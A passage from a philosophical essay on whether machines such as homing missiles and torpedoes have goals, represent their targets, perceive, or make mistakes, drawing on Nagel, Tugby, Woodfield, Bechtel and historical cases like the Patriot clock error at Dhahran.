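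If having a goal requires a feedback mechanism, behaviour alone can't settle whether something has a goal, and one may have to look inside it to find out. Nagel wanted to avoid this, partly because people can reliably tell that an animal is pursuing something without seeing what controls it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, replies that Nagel confused how we can tell that something is goal-directed with what its being goal-directed consists in. Okasha is defending the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a goal-directed process is one controlled by an inner program, but the point applies equally to feedback. Watching a missile follow an aircraft through six turns gives us excellent evidence that something in it registers the aircraft's direction, but it doesn't follow that having a goal is nothing more than behaving in this way.

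### Could the marble have a small goal?

Some philosophers would rather not exclude the marble. Nagel allowed that systems can be more or less directively organised, depending on the range of disturbances they can compensate for. Tugby wonders why we shouldn't then accept that the marble is goal-directed, but less so than a missile. He cites McShea and Gunnar Babcock as sympathetic to this view.

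Nagel wrote that if every process that restores an equilibrium counts as goal-directed, the term applies to nearly all processes and no longer distinguishes anything. This objection isn't decisive, because goal-directedness could come in degrees, as temperature does. Nearly everything has a temperature, and it is still useful to know which things are hot. A worse problem is that ranking systems by the range of disturbances they can correct may put them in the wrong order. A marble in a deep bowl comes back from a push in any direction and of almost any strength, whereas a missile can lose an aircraft that leaves its seeker's field of view. One could count kinds of disturbance and ignore their size, but then someone has to decide how many kinds there are. Anyone who defends degrees of goal-directedness needs a measure that ranks the missile above the marble, and a reason for choosing that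 measure.

Bedau also objects that if returning to a state is enough to make that state a goal, a defective machine has the wrong goal. For example, the light-seeking cart on a tilted floor settles 10 degrees to one side of the lamp and returns to that angle whenever someone kicks it. By the definition, its goal is to point 10 degrees away from the lamp. An experimenter who levelled the floor would see the cart turn to face the lamp and might revise the verdict, but on the tilted floor the cart always returns to the wrong angle.

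Another proposal is that a persistent and plastic system has a goal only if people take a suitable interest in where it ends up. Bedau rejects this because it would mean that nothing had goals before humans existed, and that undiscovered species have none now, since nobody cares about their goals. He adds that caring whether a marble gets back to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal. The first two objections are good ones for animals, but a defender could restrict the proposal to machines, which at least exist because of human interest.

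These arguments rely heavily on confident judgements about particular cases. Okasha notes that Mayr and Nagel both assumed they already knew which things are goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their definitions against those judgements. He doubts that they were entitled to assume that goal-directedness is a natural kind, an objective division in nature that science can discover. If he is right, there may be no answer to discover in the disagreement about the marble. This matters less for the missile, because almost every definition so far counts it as goal-directed, though difficulties arise when it fails.

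### A torpedo in an empty sea

Suppose a submarine crew mishears a whale and fires a homing torpedo where there is no ship. The torpedo runs until its motor stops. Most people would say it was meant to hit a ship, and many would say it was looking for one. But no route leads to a ship, so the torpedo cannot show plasticity or persistence by reaching one. Taylor raised such cases in his 1950 rejoinder, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed them in 1959, and again in his 1963 book, as a difficulty about missing goal-objects.

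The difficulty is worst for accounts that require feedback. If negative feedback means correction by signals from the target, a system with no target has no feedback, so these accounts imply that it has no goal. A 2025 paper, *Mistakes in action*, offers a partial answer by arguing that a marker for the goal, rather than the goal itself, starts and stops a goal-directed action. A torpedo that responds to sound, for example, could follow a propeller noise whether or not a ship was making it. But this doesn't resolve the case of the empty sea, where there is no noise to follow either.

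A defender of the behavioural definitions can point to other torpedoes of the same type, which have hit ships under many conditions. Scheffler described roughly this method, in which we ascribe a goal based on how similar behaviour has turned out before. This is a fair answer for a torpedo with a good record, but it doesn't cover a new type whose corrections are so strong that every specimen swings wider and wider and misses. It also doesn't cover scientists who search for a chemical element that doesn't exist. Lowell Nissen, another critic whom Tugby discusses, called such theories "trial and success" theories because they don't account for behaviour directed at goals that nothing ever reaches.

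One could accept the result and say that a torpedo in an empty sea has no goal. This is somewhat plausible, because without a signal to correct its course, the torpedo is for the time being a motor with a rudder. It has a goal only in the sense that it would start homing if a ship came within range. The same answer is hard to accept for Scheffler's cat, which is plainly after something when it crouches in front of an empty mousehole. Anyone who accepts the answer for the torpedo but not for the cat concedes a difference between them that is not in the definitions.

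### Mouse, bird or bowl of cream

If a system can fail to reach its goal, something other than the outcome has to determine what the goal was. A cat's crouching is compatible with its being after a mouse or a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby describes his baby son crying at night while his parents slept through it, and asks whether the crying was for milk, play or a cuddle. He argues that if a goal is nothing more than a pattern of behaviour, and the behaviour fits all three goals equally well, then there is no fact about which goal the baby had, so the problem isn't only one of finding out.

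Experiments can help narrow down what a system's goal is. The philosopher Larry Wright discussed freshwater plankton that change depth during the day, an example Okasha retells. The light around the plankton normally varies along with other things that matter to them, but an experimenter can use lamps to vary the light independently. Wright concluded that the plankton's goal is a steady level of light. The benefit of the behaviour is distinct from this goal. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, although Okasha considers escape from predators more likely.

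An experimenter can do the same with a torpedo by towing a loudspeaker away from a silent ship. A torpedo that steers only by sound will follow the loudspeaker. By Wright's reasoning about the plankton, its goal is then to reach a source of sound, and sinking ships is only the usual result. So a behavioural test can give the torpedo a fairly definite goal, but not the one people had in mind when they called it goal-directed. If the torpedo always both points itself straight at the sound and reaches it, the test also can't show which of the two is the goal.

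### What the cat would have done

The cat did not catch a mouse, but it would have pursued one if one had come out. Several philosophers have therefore looked to counterfactuals, statements about what would happen in circumstances that don't arise. Andrew Woodfield set out a version in his book *Teleology* (1976) as the obvious repair to Braithwaite's theory, which he did not hold himself. On the simplest version, the cat has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would catch it, adjusting its movements as needed.

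Tugby gives a counterexample to this. Suppose a cat's goal is to catch a mouse, but its owner would put down some salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would turn to the salmon. The cat would not catch the mouse, even though that was its goal until the salmon appeared. Philosophers know the pattern from C. B. Martin's example of an electric wire with a device that would cut the power the instant anything touched it. The wire is live even though current would not flow on contact.

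A possible repair, adapted from David Lewis's work on such cases, is to consider only situations in which the cat keeps its relevant inner properties for long enough. This excludes the salmon case, but not outside interference. Tugby imagines a hunting bird that keeps its inner properties but never makes a kill, because the prey where it hunts casts strange shadows that disorient the bird. The repair also allows too many goals. As Scheffler pointed out, the crouching cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it wasn't crouching there for cream.

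Woodfield's version excluded obstacles. But nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of every outcome. If an aircraft is too fast for a missile, the missile's path is the same whether we call the speed an obstacle to its goal or say that fast aircraft were never among its goals.

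Tugby has a deeper worry about what makes such counterfactuals true. The natural answer for the cat is that it would chase a mouse because it wants one, but this brings back the goal that the definition was supposed to explain. There is a better answer for the missile, because an engineer can use the circuit, the fins and the laws of motion to work out what it would do if the aircraft turned, without assuming any goal. Tugby concedes that he can't rule out some kind of reductive answer, and one seems to be available for the missile, which weakens his argument about machines. But the calculation doesn't pick out one goal from many, since the same circuit would also steer the missile towards a hot chimney.

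### Wanting, and states that resemble it

Woodfield thought that behavioural theories were wrong to start from behaviour. According to Okasha, he held that the core concept of a goal involves wanting to achieve something. He also recognised a broader concept, which covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. This explains the missing mouse, because people and cats can want what isn't there. It also settles which goal the cat has, because that depends on what the cat wants, not on everything it might chase.

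Nagel replied that a tadpole turning into a frog is clearly a goal-directed process, yet he saw no useful sense in which the tadpole's genetic material resembles a belief or a desire. Okasha thinks this is a strong reply, but adds that Woodfield may still be right in his broader suggestion that talk of goals in biology partly likens things to people. Someone who shares Woodfield's view could also say that the example shows only how far we have stretched the word "goal".

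Frederick Adams, who defended the feedback theory, proposed that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. On his view, a dial set to 20 degrees still represents the thermostat's goal if the furnace breaks down. Woodfield regarded talk of representation in such devices as a metaphor taken from minds. Even if Adams is right about the dial, a simple homing missile has no obvious counterpart to it. The missile's wiring reduces an angle to zero whatever the source of the signal, and no adjustable part stands for an aircraft. So by Adams's test, a thermostat may be more clearly goal-directed than a missile, although the missile's behaviour looks much more like hunting.

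A desire also lasts after its object is no longer perceived, as the cat's does at the mousehole. In the simple missile, the only state that depends on the aircraft disappears when the signal does. The missile therefore fails Woodfield's test if a state must last through the target's absence to be like a desire. Without that requirement, it is hard to say why the marble's tendency to roll back should not count as well.

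### Goals as powers

Tugby draws a different lesson from the failure of the definitions, proposing that the missile would reach its target in many different circumstances *because* it is directed at that outcome. On this view, the pattern of behaviour is evidence of the goal but doesn't constitute it. He models goals on dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass or the solubility of salt. After examples like Martin's live wire raised problems for counterfactual definitions of dispositions, some philosophers came to regard dispositions as real "powers" that can't be defined in other terms. Each power is directed at a particular result whether or not that result occurs, so salt is soluble even if it never gets wet.

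Tugby takes the details of his powers account from Nicholas Kroll, who holds that to be disposed to do M in circumstances C is to be in a state directed at the end of doing M in C. On this view even an electron has states directed at ends, but Tugby reserves the word "goal" for the ends of complex systems whose powers are plastic and persistent. He doesn't claim to have proved that no reductive definition can work, and he offers the powers account as an explanation of many goals, perhaps not all. He admits, for example, that it has trouble with impossible goals. A man might try to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light, but it is implausible that anyone has the power to do that.

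On this account, a heat-seeking missile in storage has a latent goal, which becomes active at launch. The missile really has this goal, whatever its designers intended, and needs no mind to have it. The account also has an advantage over Braithwaite's and Nagel's because it can handle the case of a torpedo in an empty sea. The torpedo's power to hit ships doesn't require a ship to be there, just as the salt's solubility doesn't require water.

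Critics have complained that Kroll's basic notion of being directed at an end is no clearer than the notion of a disposition that it is meant to explain. Tugby holds that a power is directed at a type of event, and that such types exist even if no event of the type ever happens. Someone who thinks that the circuit diagram already accounts for everything the missile does and would do has little reason to accept so much metaphysics to explain missiles.

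The account is also less definite about the missile's goal than it first appears. According to Tugby, the goal is whatever the system's characteristic powers are directed towards. But the missile has powers to reach both aircraft and hot chimneys, and both powers are plastic and persistent. Anyone who knows that air forces buy these missiles to hit aircraft will naturally call the first power characteristic. If only the missile's present construction counts, we can credit it with at most a power to close in on sources of heat.

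The cart whose corrections were too strong is a harder test. Kroll holds that a process directed at an end would reach that end if uninterrupted. With *k* at 2.2, the cart never reaches the lamp although nothing interrupts it, so by Kroll's principle its movement is not directed at the lamp. Yet Tugby counts machines that overshoot and never recover among the failures that a theory of goals should explain. He could say that the cart has the power to reach the lamp but the setting of *k* interferes with it from within, since he allows that a bird can have the power to kill prey even if something in its own make-up always prevents the kill. But the setting is as much a part of the cart's steering as the motor and the sensor are. Treating the setting as interference and the other parts as the power assumes that the cart ought to reach the lamp, and the obvious ground for assuming this is that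 its builder wanted it to.

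## Does the missile perceive its target, or does a map stand in for perception?

Unlike the cat at the mousehole, a simple homing missile has nothing to guide it once it loses its target's signal. Engineers can give a missile a running record of where its target is heading, or a map of the country it has to cross. Such a missile might be said to know where things are. It may also perceive them, and so resemble a hunting falcon in more than the shape of its path, but that depends on what is inside it.

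### Wires, estimates and maps

In a direct-wired missile, the fins respond only to the seeker's present reading or to how fast it is changing. The light-seeking cart works the same way. If a cloud hides the aircraft, the missile flies straight on or follows whatever stray heat it picks up.

A tracking missile steers by an estimate of the target's bearing, which its computer updates with each reading. Suppose the estimate is 20 degrees from north and rising by 2 degrees a second. The computer predicts 22 degrees for the next second, but the seeker reads 23. The extra degree could be noise or the beginning of a turn, so the computer goes only part of the way towards the new reading. If *x* is the estimated bearing, *v* its estimated rate of change, *z* the new reading and *t* the time between readings, a simple rule is

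predicted bearing *p* = *x* + *vt*

new *x* = *p* + *a*(*z* − *p*)

new *v* = *v* + (*b*/*t*)(*z* − *p*).

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, the new estimate is 22.5 degrees, rising by 2.2 degrees a second. If the aircraft then spends three seconds in a cloud, the corrections stop but the predictions continue, to 24.7, 26.9 and 29.1 degrees. When the aircraft comes out, the seeker is pointing roughly the right way, unless the pilot turned inside the cloud. A direct-wired missile can also intercept its target, as the peregrine's rule shows, but only while it has a signal.

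A map-guided cruise missile can reach a bridge hundreds of kilometres away that gives off no signal, which neither of the other designs can do. It isn't strictly a homing device, because it needs no signal from its target. It carries a grid of ground heights for strips of land along its route. A radar altimeter measures how far the missile is above the ground, and subtracting this from its height above sea level gives the height of the ground. After several measurements, the computer searches the map for the track that best fits these ground heights.

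| Source of the heights | Ground heights in metres | Total difference from the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in flight | 120, 150, 140, 90 | |
| Map, track A | 118, 152, 141, 88 | 7 |
| Map, track B | 100, 130, 160, 120 | 90 |
| Map, track C | 150, 140, 90, 80 | 100 |

If a check against its map indicates that the missile is almost certainly over track A, but its planned route runs along track B, it turns. Between these checks it works out its position from gyroscopes and accelerometers, which record its movements. Some missiles also compare camera pictures with stored scenes. A map lets a missile take a roundabout route to a place that none of its sensors can yet detect. But a map is of little use against an aircraft, because nobody can store in advance where the aircraft will be, and it can mislead the missile if the landscape has changed.

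### A small-scale model of reality

In 1943, the year of the feedback paper, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik published *The Nature of Explanation*. He suggested that an animal may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. The animal could use this model to try out several actions, choose the best, and prepare for a situation before it arose. Craik counted as a model any physical system whose parts are related in the same way as the parts of what it imitates. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as the tides do. He also mentioned the anti-aircraft predictor, the kind of machine that Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build.

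The tracking missile fits this description quite well while its target is in the cloud. The numbers in its computer change as the aircraft's bearing would if the pilot kept flying steadily, and the computer can also calculate future bearings. But it models only one object moving in one way, and the missile doesn't use the model to compare the results of different actions, such as turning now or waiting.

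The terrain map has a richer structure, since the heights in the grid are arranged like the hills. In the design described above, though, the computer uses the map only to find where the missile is, and the people who planned the flight chose the route. A missile that used its map to compare two routes to the bridge and took the better one would come much closer to what Craik had in mind, while the direct-wired missile has no map to use this way.

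### What the good regulator theorem proves

Craik offered his model as a hypothesis about how brains work. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that something like it is unavoidable. They took their framework from Sommerhoff. Disturbances cause events S in a system, a regulator responds with events R, and S and R together produce an outcome Z. For a missile, S can be the way the aircraft turns, R the way the missile turns, and Z a hit or a miss. Their measure of success is how little the outcomes vary, which they express as the entropy

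H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. If the outcome is always the same, H(Z) is zero. The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible H(Z) gives one fixed response to each event in S. In mathematical terms, there is a mapping *h* from S to R.

To prove this, suppose that one of the best regulators sometimes gives different responses to the same event, and that these lead to different outcomes. By using one response more often and the other less, it could make the frequencies of the two outcomes more unequal and so lower the entropy. This is impossible, because the entropy is already as low as it can be. All the regulator's responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it would do just as well with only one of them.

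A missile can count as an optimal regulator in this sense even if it always misses. Suppose the aircraft turns left or right equally often, and the missile hits it only by turning the same way. If the missile turns at random, the entropy of the outcomes is 1 bit, the highest possible with two outcomes. If it always turns with the aircraft, it always hits, and the entropy is zero. If it always turns the opposite way, it always misses, but the entropy is still zero, so it is also an optimal regulator, and its responses are a mapping of the aircraft's turns. Sommerhoff's scheme, which Conant and Ashby set out first, includes a set of good outcomes and would exclude this missile, but their proof uses only the entropy.

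"Model" is an equally weak term here. It means a fixed pairing of events with responses, and a direct-wired missile already has that, because each reading goes with one position of the fins. So the theorem doesn't show that a good missile needs an estimate, a map, or anything that can predict events. If one response were best whatever the aircraft did, a regulator that always gave it would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, although they considered these needlessly complex. They also concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival, which follows in their sense of "model" but not in Craik's.

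Conant and Ashby distinguished control by the error from control by the cause. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is control by the error, which they called primitive because some error has to occur before anything can correct it. In control by the cause, the cow responds before its blood cools. When icy air blows past, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already registered the cold. A homing missile is controlled by the error, as is the cart, which is why the cart lags behind a moving lamp. To be controlled by the cause, a missile would have to register the pilot moving the controls before the aircraft turned. The tracking missile can't do this, so it steers as if the aircraft will carry on as before and has to correct its course once the aircraft turns.

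### Robots that keep checking

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, argued in the 1980s and 1990s that a robot can often do better without a central model of the world. He objected to robots that sensed their surroundings, built a description of them, used it to plan an action and then carried out the plan. Wheeler explains in *Active Perception in Meaningful Worlds* that when the world keeps changing, an accurate description takes so much computing to maintain that it may be out of date before the robot acts, and that an animal that worked this way could be eaten before it acted.

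Brooks instead built robots in layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors for one kind of behaviour, such as avoiding objects or exploring. The layers run at the same time and affect one another only by suppressing or inhibiting signals. When the robot has to locate a wall, it senses the wall again.

Wheeler describes a robot by Franceschini and colleagues that uses this kind of direct visual feedback to steer around obstacles. They designed it to find stationary goals, but it also found moving ones. Wheeler thinks most machines that link sensing and movement this closely can do the same, as long as the goal doesn't move too fast. The exception, he notes, is when the sensors are actually detecting something else in a fixed relation to the goal, such as a window. The robot will then go wrong when the goal moves.

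Barbara Webb's robot cricket, which Wheeler also discusses, shows how a machine can find the right target without a separate process for recognising it. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards the male's song. She is too small relative to the song's wavelength for it to be much louder at one ear than at the other. Webb's robot tested another way to locate the song, using a passage that connects the two ears. Each eardrum responds to sound from outside combined with sound that has come through the passage from the other side, and how much the two cancel depends on which way the cricket is facing. The mechanism steers properly only with the right song, and Webb says that this amounts to recognising it.

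An engineer could similarly build a heat-seeker whose fins respond only to the wavelengths that aircraft engines emit. It would not steer toward most chimneys, but nothing in it would classify anything as a chimney or an aircraft.

Brooks didn't deny that useful information passes through such machines. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study named after his best-known paper, reports that he later complained that critics took him to be against representation altogether. Wheeler also accepts that states of the nervous system come between sensing and moving. He and Brooks reject the idea that a robot has to build a central, general-purpose description before it can act.

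There is a good case that a missile chasing an aircraft in clear air doesn't need a map. A map would add nothing to what the heat of the engines already provides, and a slow computation could make the missile miss. But a missile can't sense a bridge that is still beyond the horizon. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that long-range planning and other tasks involving absent things need representations, a view Bechtel discusses in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. The map-guided missile is a clear example, although its map needn't be a general description of the world.

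### Does the governor's arm angle stand for the engine's speed?

The direct-wired missile is the hardest of the three to classify, and philosophers have argued the question out over a simpler machine, Watt's steam governor. At a steady speed the governor's arms, which work the steam valve, settle at an angle *θ* from the vertical, where

cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*Ω²).

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of an arm and Ω the spindle's rotation speed. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute. Someone who knew the length of the arms could work out the speed from the angle.

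The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who wanted to explain thought without computation, denied in 1995 that the angle of the arms in Watt's governor represents the engine's speed. He contrasted the governor with an imaginary computerised one, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve and then move it. Watt's governor has no such steps. Its arms, the valve and the engine all change at once, and each continuously affects the others.

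Bechtel thinks the angle of the governor's arms does represent the flywheel's speed. On his account, a representation carries information about something for a user, which relies on it to act. Here the angle carries information about the speed, and the user is the valve mechanism. The flywheel's speed can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something the valve mechanism could use. Van Gelder had objected that standard explanations of the governor never mention representation. Bechtel replies that these explanations already rely on the arms' standing in for the speed, so they don't need the word.

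Van Gelder also argued that the angle and the speed don't properly correlate, because the formula holds only when the speed is steady. If the engine suddenly has less work and speeds up, the heavy arms take time to rise, and they move the valve even while they lag. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late or partly wrong and still be a representation. This seems right, since signals from an animal's eyes also take time to reach its muscles. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relation he considered too subtle for one simply to stand for the other. But as Bechtel says, a thing can stand in for something and also affect it. For example, a driver's view of the road guides the steering, which in turn changes the view.

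Bechtel's argument is stronger, but partly because his standard for representation is so low. By that standard, the direct-wired missile also contains a representation, since the voltage from its seeker carries information about the direction of a heat source for the circuit that moves the fins. He calls such representations "very low-level" and admits that the governor isn't a particularly interesting case. He also appeals to what Watt designed the arms to do, which leaves open whether the meaning belongs to the machine or only to its maker. Van Gelder's opposition to representation was also limited, since he and Robert Port allowed that many features of systems like the governor could count as representations.

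A stricter standard requires that a device be able to use the state when the thing it stands for is out of reach. The governor fails because its arms drop when the engine stops, and the direct-wired missile fails because its voltage disappears when the heat does. The tracking missile's estimate meets the standard for as long as its predictions remain useful, and the terrain map meets it even before launch. This standard is more helpful for comparing missiles with the waiting cat, because it picks out the machines that have information they can use when their target is absent. But an estimate of where an aircraft is doesn't stand for hitting it, so meeting the standard doesn't show that a machine represents its goal, which is what Woodfield's critics wanted to say of simpler devices.

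### From a map to perception

The neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision, as Wheeler summarises it, gives some support to the idea that perception is mainly the making of an inner map. On Marr's account, the visual system starts with flat images on the retina, works out distances and directions from the viewer's position, and ends with a description of an object's three-dimensional shape that is the same from every viewpoint. A map-guided missile carries a map, which on this view seems to be most of what it needs to perceive, but it does almost none of the work of making one. Surveyors measured the hills and programmers loaded the results, so the missile only has to find its place on the map. In this respect the map stands in for perception, though the missile still needs its altimeter to connect the map with the land below.

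Wheeler thinks that perception is something an agent does in the course of acting. He borrows an example from John Haugeland, who pointed out that people can do more than identify what is in a refrigerator. They can also steer a hand past whatever stands in front of the orange juice and take the juice out without a spill. By this standard, the direct-wired missile has a better claim to perception than a map-reader that seldom checks its position, because it continuously adjusts its movements to what it senses. However, Wheeler limits perception to agents whose behaviour improves their chances of survival, and a missile destroys itself when it does its job well.

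Many people would say that the missile also lacks experience. When you watch an aircraft cross the sky, it looks a certain way to you, and there is no reason to think that it looks any way to a missile. John Searle, in his 1983 book on intentionality, treated a conscious visual experience as part of ordinary seeing. On that view, no map or estimate would be enough for seeing, however well it guided the fins. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, makes a similar distinction, finding Brooks's approach promising for intelligent agents but not for conscious ones.

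The main evidence that perception doesn't always require experience comes from blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can point to a light there far more accurately than they would by chance. Ned Block and others take such cases to show that people can perceive unconsciously, while some critics suspect that the patients have faint experiences they don't report. Even if Block is right, blindsight shows at most that missiles' lack of experience doesn't by itself rule out their perceiving.

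Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), looked for the beginnings of perception in what he called constancies, capacities to pick out the same feature of the world even when its effect on the senses changes. A plate looks round from the side even though its image on the retina is an oval. A direct-wired missile has no such capacity. If it turns 10 degrees to the left, the angle its seeker measures changes by 10 degrees, just as if the target had moved. A tracking missile can subtract its own turn and keep its estimate of the target's bearing the same, which is at least a simple counterpart of constancy.

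A tracking missile is still a long way from recognising an aircraft as an object. Brooks described the traditional assumption that a machine needs a model of separate things, which it identifies and follows over time. The missile might manage part of this. If two aircraft crossed in front of it, it could keep an estimate of each one's direction and assign each new reading to the estimate that fitted better. But it would only be following two moving directions, and nothing in it would register that an aircraft has a far side or that one aircraft can't fly through the other. The cat at the mousehole probably does better, since it seems to expect that a mouse that went in can come out again.

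An animal can also use what it perceives in more ways than a missile can. A cat that sees a mouse may chase it, wait for it or lose interest, and may back away if the animal turns out to be a large rat. In a direct-wired missile, the angle to the target only moves the fins. Bechtel mentions a proposal by Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith that information first acquired for one task can take a new form that makes it available for others. If perception requires this, a map that serves only to steer a missile to one bridge is not enough, however accurate it is.

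The requirement has to be modest, or it would exclude much of animal vision. The cricket's hearing mechanism has a single use. Wheeler reports Dana Ballard's argument that even human vision may consist largely of special-purpose processes, each serving a particular kind of behaviour. The requirement also makes perception depend on more than the map. Engineers could connect the same grid of heights to systems that choose a safer route, find a place to land or warn another missile about a hill. This would strengthen the case that the machine perceives the land it is flying over, even though the map would be no more accurate.

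## When a missile chases a decoy, has it made a mistake?

Anything that can perceive can also misperceive, as when someone glances down a street and takes a piece of crumpled paper for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, which gives this example, notes that philosophers often regard a capacity for such mistakes as essential to representation. A state that represents only cats must be wrong when something else triggers it. So if a missile that follows a decoy is mistaken in this sense, something in the missile represents its proper target.

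Something can fail at its purpose without being mistaken, however. *Naturalizing intentionality* gives the examples of a stomach, whose purpose is to digest food, and a blink, whose purpose is to keep sand out of the eye. Either can fail, but neither is about anything. Similarly, the cart whose corrections are too strong never reaches its lamp, although its sensor gives the right direction every time. Looking at what went wrong in some real cases helps show whether a missile can also be mistaken.

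### A merchant ship in place of a warship

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired Exocets, radar-guided anti-ship missiles, at a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers Hermes and Invincible. The ships took standard protective measures, including releasing chaff, which reflects radar. The minister Peter Blaker later told the British Parliament that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). Royal Museums Greenwich records that two Exocets hit the ship, which was still carrying helicopters. Fire then destroyed it.

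The missiles themselves seem to have worked properly. Their radar picked up echoes from a large ship, and they flew to it as they would have flown to a carrier. The question Blaker was answering assumed that the Argentines had aimed at Hermes, but he replied only that they had fired at the group. Whether the missiles hit the wrong ship depends on what the pilots and their commanders wanted to hit, and they may have considered a ship full of helicopters an acceptable target.

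Five days later an Exocet's radar picked up the frigate Avenger, but the missile missed. The Royal Naval Association's *30 May* says it missed because it was "deceived". Taken literally, the word implies that the missile mistook one thing for another. But the decoy worked because the designers wanted the missile to hit ships and had built it to follow radar echoes, which other things can also produce. If they believed that only ships would produce such echoes, the mistake was theirs. If they knew about decoys and accepted that some missiles would miss, only the missile could have made a mistake.

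### A clock that lost a third of a second

The American Patriot system tracks incoming aircraft and missiles with a ground radar and launches missiles to intercept them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the auditors of the US Congress, gives the number of Americans killed as 28. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* adds that the attack wounded 97 people and that the battery did not fire.

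The auditors traced the failure to the way the computer kept time. After the radar detected something like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then ignored anything the radar picked up outside a limited area around that point. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part before it could make the prediction. Because it could hold only 24 binary digits, the conversion lost slightly less than a millionth of the time since the last restart. The search area moved off the target by roughly

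shift = speed of target × error in time.

GAO's figures correspond to a speed of about 2,000 metres a second.

| Hours since restart | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the Scud would lie outside the area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

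Several people had made false assumptions. The designers expected the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and to operate for only a few hours in one place. Two weeks before the attack, the army learned from Israeli data that the search area had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Army officials corrected the software, but assumed other users didn't run their systems for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on again, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

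An inquiry into blame can reasonably stop with these people. But unlike with the Exocets, something inside the Patriot was wrong as well. The Exocets steered towards a ship that was there. The Patriot's computer held a prediction of the Scud's position that was off by nearly 700 metres, which looks much more like a false belief.

### The torpedo that came back

On 24 October 1944, the crew of the American submarine Tang prepared to finish off a damaged Japanese transport ship with their last two torpedoes. They spent about an hour checking both and found that the steering mechanism moved freely, according to the U.S. Navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*. The first torpedo ran straight. The second broke the surface, curved sharply left and kept turning. Tang tried to evade it at emergency speed, but the torpedo hit near the stern about twenty seconds after firing. Only nine men survived,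 according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang I (SS-306)*.

The Navy called this a malfunction, and the steering did malfunction. But the exploder worked as designed. It armed itself after about 200 yards and went off when the torpedo struck something, as it would have done against the transport. The torpedo was not a homing device, and nothing in it registered any ship, so it can't have mistaken Tang for the target.

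It is also hard to blame anyone. The crew had checked the torpedo, and the Ashburton Guardian's *Freakish Fate* (1945) counted the loss among the "freaks of the Pacific war". But the Navy had evidence that another submarine, Tullibee, had sunk itself in the same way seven months earlier. Navy engineers later worked on a device to prevent circular runs, so they evidently thought a better design could remove the danger.

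According to a historian cited by the wreck diver John Chatterton (2015), German commanders knew of problems with their T-5 torpedo, which steered by sound, and twice told submarine captains to dive deep after firing one in case it came back and hit them. If a T-5 turned towards the noise of its own submarine, its steering could still be working perfectly. The crew would certainly say that it was following the wrong noise, but it is less clear that anything in the torpedo would be wrong.

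### Aircraft, flare or heat?

A missile that turns towards any strong source of heat may follow a flare instead of an aircraft. Its seeker enters a certain state when there is heat to the left. If this state means "aircraft to the left", it is false when only a flare is there. If it means "aircraft or flare to the left", or just "heat to the left", it is true.

| What the state means | Set off by an aircraft | By a flare | By a hot chimney | By an electrical fault, with no heat |
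|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aircraft there" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Aircraft or flare there" | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Heat there" | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

The rows differ only in which occasions count as errors, so more experiments on the missile won't settle which row is correct. An engineer may already know exactly what sets off the state and how the fins respond, and those facts are the same for every row.

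The simplest theory of meaning, on which a state represents whatever causes it, makes the problem worse. If crumpled paper makes you think of a cat, then on this theory your thought is about cats or crumpled paper, and so it is true of the paper. The theory makes the missile right about the flare, but it also turns every other possible error into a correct use. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this objection, called it the disjunction problem, because the theory produces contents with an "or" that shouldn't be there. A useful theory has to pick out which of its causes a state represents. The most popular attempts, known as teleological theories or teleosemantics, do this by asking what the state, or the system that uses it, is for.

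### Dretske and the magnetic bacteria

Fred Dretske started from a relation he called indication. An event R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions, C is certain whenever R occurs:

P(C | R) = 1.

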